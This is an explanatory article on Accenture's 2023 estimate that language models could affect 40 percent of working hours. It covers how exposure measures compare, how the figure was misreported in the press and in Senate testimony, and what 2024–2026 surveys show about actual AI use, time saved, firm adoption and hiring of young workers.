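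More recent ratings support a higher position for legal work. The 2026 index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* raises the legal group from 0.49 to 0.60 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while office support has one of the largest reductions of any group. The index is partly fitted to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, which skews it towards the occupations of Claude's users, so it is not a neutral way to choose between the 2023 studies.

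### How far exposure measures agree

Most studies of how closely such estimates agree use the OpenAI team's scores, because Accenture and Goldman Sachs published only group averages in 2023. The scores appear to match other measures well. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 with scores from the International Labour Organization, where 1 is a perfect match. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 with an older index by Felten and colleagues, which links AI's capabilities to the abilities each occupation requires.

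Much of this agreement comes from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* measured how well AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its scores correlated with the OpenAI team's β at 0.91 to 0.92 across all tasks, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 when the researchers left out tasks that AI could not physically do. Some disagreement is expected because the measures define exposure differently, but it is also much harder to rank office jobs against each other than to distinguish them from physical jobs.

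Measures agree even less about the overall level of exposure. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the OpenAI team's instructions to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14 to 51 percent across the models. One model classified 3 percent of occupations as high risk, and another classified 51 percent. Yin also said that the models' rankings barely correlated, which conflicts with what Henseke and colleagues found and weakens the case for trusting rankings over levels.

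Even with the ratings held fixed, the weight given to added software can greatly change the result. *Who Counts as Exposed?* used GPT-4's original ratings to count US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million when tasks that depend on added software or images got no weight, 36.2 million when they got half weight, as in β, and 74.1 million when they got full weight. Data on what LLMs can do wouldn't settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today.

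These choices also affect research on jobs. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that policy research still builds on the OpenAI team's 2023 scores, although they fit present conditions less and less well. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) used six exposure measures to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. Five gave clearly negative coefficients, between -0.262 and -0.197. The sixth, based on the text of patents, gave +0.023, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yin and colleagues found a similar problem even with the definition of exposure held fixed. Their county-level estimates ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model rated the tasks.

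## Reception, and what affected hours have meant in practice

The 40 percent estimate spread quickly in 2023, usually without its definitions, and some later documents gave the wrong source for the figures. Surveys available by 2026 show that active use of generative AI takes up about 6 percent of working hours in the United States and saves about 2 percent.

### How the number travelled

In his Fortune essay of May 2023, Daugherty warned readers not to confuse hours with jobs, but he also strengthened the claim. Accenture had written that LLMs "can" affect 40 percent of hours, while he wrote that generative AI "will impact" them. For customer service, he cited an MIT and Stanford study that suggested a 14 percent gain in productivity. Accenture had judged that AI could change nine of the 13 tasks in a customer service job, so AI can affect a large share of a job while raising productivity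 fairly modestly.

Some press coverage also reported Accenture's figures as shares of tasks instead of shares of working time. In September 2023, Voicebot's *The Industries Where Generative AI will Have the Most Impact on Jobs* charted the results by industry and presented Accenture's 54 percent for banking as the share of tasks with high automation potential.

In a December 2023 toolkit for businesses, the World Economic Forum presented Accenture's 62 and 40 percent figures as findings of its September white paper with Accenture, although Accenture had already published both in March. Within a few pages, the toolkit gave the smaller figure as "40%", "up to 40%" and "over 40%".

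Accenture managing director Morley Ryan (2023), in *AI and the Future of Work*, told a US Senate subcommittee on 31 October 2023 that LLMs would affect about 40 percent of all working hours. She gave no source, but added that this did not mean AI would replace those hours. Just before this, she said in her written testimony that AI could raise US productivity by as much as 40 percent. That figure came from a different Accenture study, which looked ahead to 2035, and is unrelated to affected hours.

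A day later, Accenture's *AI Insight Forum* (2023) statement to a group of senators repeated the productivity claim and the 62 percent figure, but left out the 40 percent of hours. It credited the 62 percent to the white paper by its partner, the World Economic Forum, which had taken the figure from Accenture. Both Senate documents also credited the white paper with the 13-task customer service example, which Accenture had published six months earlier. A senator checking the footnotes could easily have thought that the World Economic Forum had reached these results independently.

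In 2026, Accenture and the Wharton School estimated that AI agents could affect more than half of working hours. Tech.co's *50% of Working Hours to Be Conducted by AI* (2026) misread this as a forecast that agents would carry out half of all working hours in the near future. The article also called healthcare "largely untouched", although by its own figures 41 percent of healthcare hours were within reach of software agents or robots. Lichtenberg's *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (2026) had already described the same hours more accurately as "subject to reshaping".

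Tech.co's main error was to report what could happen as a prediction. The same headline about the 2023 figure would have been less accurate, because that figure counted tasks in full even if an LLM could do only part of them.

### Objections and replies

Few critics seem to have challenged the 40 percent estimate specifically, and most of the relevant criticism is about exposure estimates in general. Consultancy.uk was sceptical of Accenture in *UK could be G7 leader in GenAI, but businesses remain unconvinced* (2024), but that article was about a later forecast that generative AI could almost double Britain's economic growth.

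Accenture's commercial interest is the most obvious reason to doubt the estimate. In the testimony that included the 40 percent figure, Morley Ryan also described the firm as "the top partner of most of the leading technology and AI companies". Accenture could reply that researchers using other methods also found large potential, although OpenAI had a similar interest in the result. A stronger defence is that Accenture has since published survey results that are much less flattering to AI, though these also suggest that companies need help from consultants.

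Another objection is that nobody outside Accenture can check the March 2023 ratings. The white paper's appendix only partly addresses this, because it documents a later exercise.

Economists' main complaint about exposure is that it leaves out most of what determines an economic effect. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set this out in a simple model. The productivity gain from generative AI is the sum, over all tasks, of three quantities multiplied together:

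share of all work × share of workers who use AI for the task × productivity gain for those users

Accenture estimated that 40 percent of working hours are spent on tasks that an LLM could change. Suppose 30 percent of workers used an LLM for those tasks and became 20 percent more productive at them. The overall gain would be 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 2.4 percent. If both the share of users and their productivity gain doubled, the overall gain would be 9.6 percent, with the same 40 percent of hours affected.

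In this model, workers adopt AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the difficulties of using it, such as the effort of learning and restrictions on confidential data. These difficulties vary by task and worker. Bick and colleagues compared several exposure scores with survey data on AI use and found that the scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives medical secretaries as an example. Exposure scores predicted that 61 percent would use AI, but only 16.8 percent did, probably because they handle sensitive records.

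Paying for the tools is another cost, including for Accenture. *Accenture Just Capped Employees’ Claude Spending at $29 a Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that some of the firm's employees had been spending $1,000 a month on Anthropic's Claude before the cap.

A fair defence of the original report against these criticisms is that exposure describes potential and was never meant to forecast adoption, since the report said "can". This defence is less convincing for Daugherty's essay and the Senate testimony, which both said "will". An earlier example also suggests caution in reading such estimates as forecasts. Anthropic noted in a March 2026 study that earlier research had found roughly a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

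Accenture's estimate has no threshold for how much a task must change to count as "affected". If a slight change is enough, almost no evidence could show that 40 percent is too high. Setting a threshold makes an estimate testable, but the choice can determine the result, as Tomlinson and colleagues found in their Microsoft study of chatbot use. When they counted an activity as covered only if it made up at least 1 percent of all chat activity, almost no US workers had half of their work in covered activities, but at 0.01 percent almost all did. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, so Accenture's comparisons between occupations are probably easier to defend than its total.

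### What people use chatbots for

Tomlinson and colleagues analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. They drew half at random from all conversations and half at random from those that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A language model matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, the level of detail that Accenture appears to have used.

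The researchers classified what the user wanted to achieve separately from what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI is training the user to operate it. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common.

The team then calculated an applicability score for each occupation. It added up the occupation's covered activities, weighted by importance and relevance, after multiplying each by how often the AI completed the task and how often it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. Interpreters and translators scored highest, at 0.49. Customer service representatives scored 0.44, telemarketers 0.40 and management analysts 0.35, while roofers and cleaners scored close to zero. These scores can be used to rank occupations, but they are not shares of working time.

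The scores correlated at 0.73 with the OpenAI team's predictions for occupations, which suggests that exposure estimates were broadly right about where people would use LLMs. The results fit less well with Accenture's split between automation and augmentation. Copilot could help users with more of their work than it could do itself, whereas Accenture had classed more than three quarters of affected hours as automation. However, the conversations come from a 2024 chatbot, and agents that carry out several steps alone might give a different result.

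Anthropic compared theoretical exposure with actual use of its own model, Claude. Its measure, called observed exposure, counts a task as covered if an LLM could in theory speed it up and there is enough recorded work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use counts in full, and use that assists a person counts half. Anthropic then averaged across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the share of time it takes.

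In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reached 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure. The two measures differed on authorising drug refills, for example, which the OpenAI team had rated as fully exposed but Anthropic had not seen Claude do.

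The 33 percent figure leaves out all use of other companies' models, and counting assistance at half weight lowers it further, so it does not show that AI has reached only a third of its potential in computing. Anthropic's data support the general direction of exposure estimates, since 97 percent of the tasks it observed fell into categories that the OpenAI team had rated as feasible. But the OpenAI team used a stricter test than Accenture did, so the data do not directly support Accenture's test.

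Chat records also contain little information about who the user is. Bick and colleagues compared task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with their own survey, and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The category includes both lawyers editing contracts and scientists editing papers. Occupation scores based on chat records are therefore likely to be inaccurate, and none of these records show what share of the working week people spend using AI.

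### Hours of use and hours saved

The evidence closest to Accenture's measure, working hours, comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Economists Bick, Blandin and Deming use it to track generative AI use every quarter. Respondents who used AI for work in the previous week report how many days they used it and roughly how long they actively used it on those days. The answers are ranges, such as one to four hours, so the economists calculate lower and upper bounds for total use and publish the midpoint.

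Bick, Blandin and Deming measure time savings in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by asking users to estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. They count people who did not use it as having saved no time.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives results up to the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the share saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. The table converts these shares of working hours into hours per 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI.

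| Measure | Share of US working hours | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture's affected hours, 2023 | 40% | 16 hours |
| Hours with AI assistance, mid-2026 | 6.3% | About 2.5 hours |
| Hours saved, mid-2026 | 2.2% | About 53 minutes |

Three years after Accenture's report, assisted hours were about a sixth of the affected hours it had estimated, but the two measures differ somewhat. If a worker spends ten minutes getting a draft from an LLM and 50 minutes revising it, the survey counts ten minutes, while Accenture would count the full hour. The survey also misses AI that people use without noticing, such as in writing suggestions. The true gap is probably smaller than the table shows, but hidden use would have to be very large to close it.

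The savings figure depends on people's own estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, and those estimates may be inaccurate. The 2.2 percent implies that an hour of active use saves about 21 minutes, and that the average user saves a little over two hours a week. The results in the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) are broadly similar. Thirty-one percent of recent users said AI had saved them one to two hours, a quarter said less than an hour, and 15 percent said three to four hours.

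Bick and colleagues found that most of the growth in AI use at work since 2024 came from new users, while the average time each user spent with it stayed about level. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they also asked nearly 14,000 workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupations. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had adoption rates above 50 percent, and none exceeded 70 percent.

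People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI at all. The economists found that more experienced users applied it to more of their tasks, which suggests that use may spread as people learn. If so, low use in 2026 does not show that Accenture overestimated the share of working hours AI could affect.

The pattern across occupations is more of a problem for Accenture's estimate. Accenture ranked office and administrative support near the top, but only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks used AI for their jobs. The survey found that clerical workers in general used AI less than their predicted exposure suggested, possibly because of privacy rules and limited technical skills. By contrast, Equitable Growth reported that 70.9 percent of special education teachers used AI, about twice what common exposure measures predicted. Some of these occupations had few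 respondents, so their exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### From individual use to company results

Accenture found a similar gap between potential and practice in Britain. Its *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (2026) reports two surveys from February and March 2026, one of 1,891 UK employees and one of 510 business leaders in the UK and Ireland. Nearly one in five workers used generative AI every day, three times the rate in 2024. About a quarter of employees said their team had restructured a major process around AI.

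Among the executives, 46 percent said AI had so far had little effect on profit and loss, and more than a quarter said switching it off would have little immediate impact on their organisation. Accenture, which estimated that AI could enhance 82 percent of UK working hours, argued that the reported effects were small because firms had not yet reorganised their work, as happened with earlier technologies. That explanation is plausible, but it also helps Accenture sell advice on reorganisation, and the surveys can't rule out the simpler possibility that AI has little to offer in many of those hours.

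US firms have also adopted AI more slowly than their employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reported that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. The two figures measure different things, since a large employer counts as one firm but has many workers, and some employees use AI at firms that have not adopted it.

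Anthropic is an example of a company that has reorganised thoroughly around AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

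At Anthropic, human attention then became the limit. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, so employees spent time building tools to monitor the agents instead. Accenture's 2023 estimate was based on existing jobs, so it could not include the agents' hours or the new work of supervising them. Anthropic's staff build the technology, and the company has an interest in showing that it works, so its results may not apply to an ordinary insurer or law firm.

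### Hiring and employment

The same study found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as agents spread. Evidence from the wider US economy also suggests an effect on young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

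Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers saw no widespread job losses. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from people leaving or losing their jobs.

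The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. This suggests that Accenture was right to separate automation from augmentation, although the ADP study based that distinction on how people actually use AI, not on Accenture's ratings.

It remains uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI. The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap was also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

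Unemployment figures show even less effect from AI. Anthropic compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with workers who had none, and found no clear difference in how their unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release. It estimated that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one. Young people were 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant, and some of those not hired may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to education. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, still saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).
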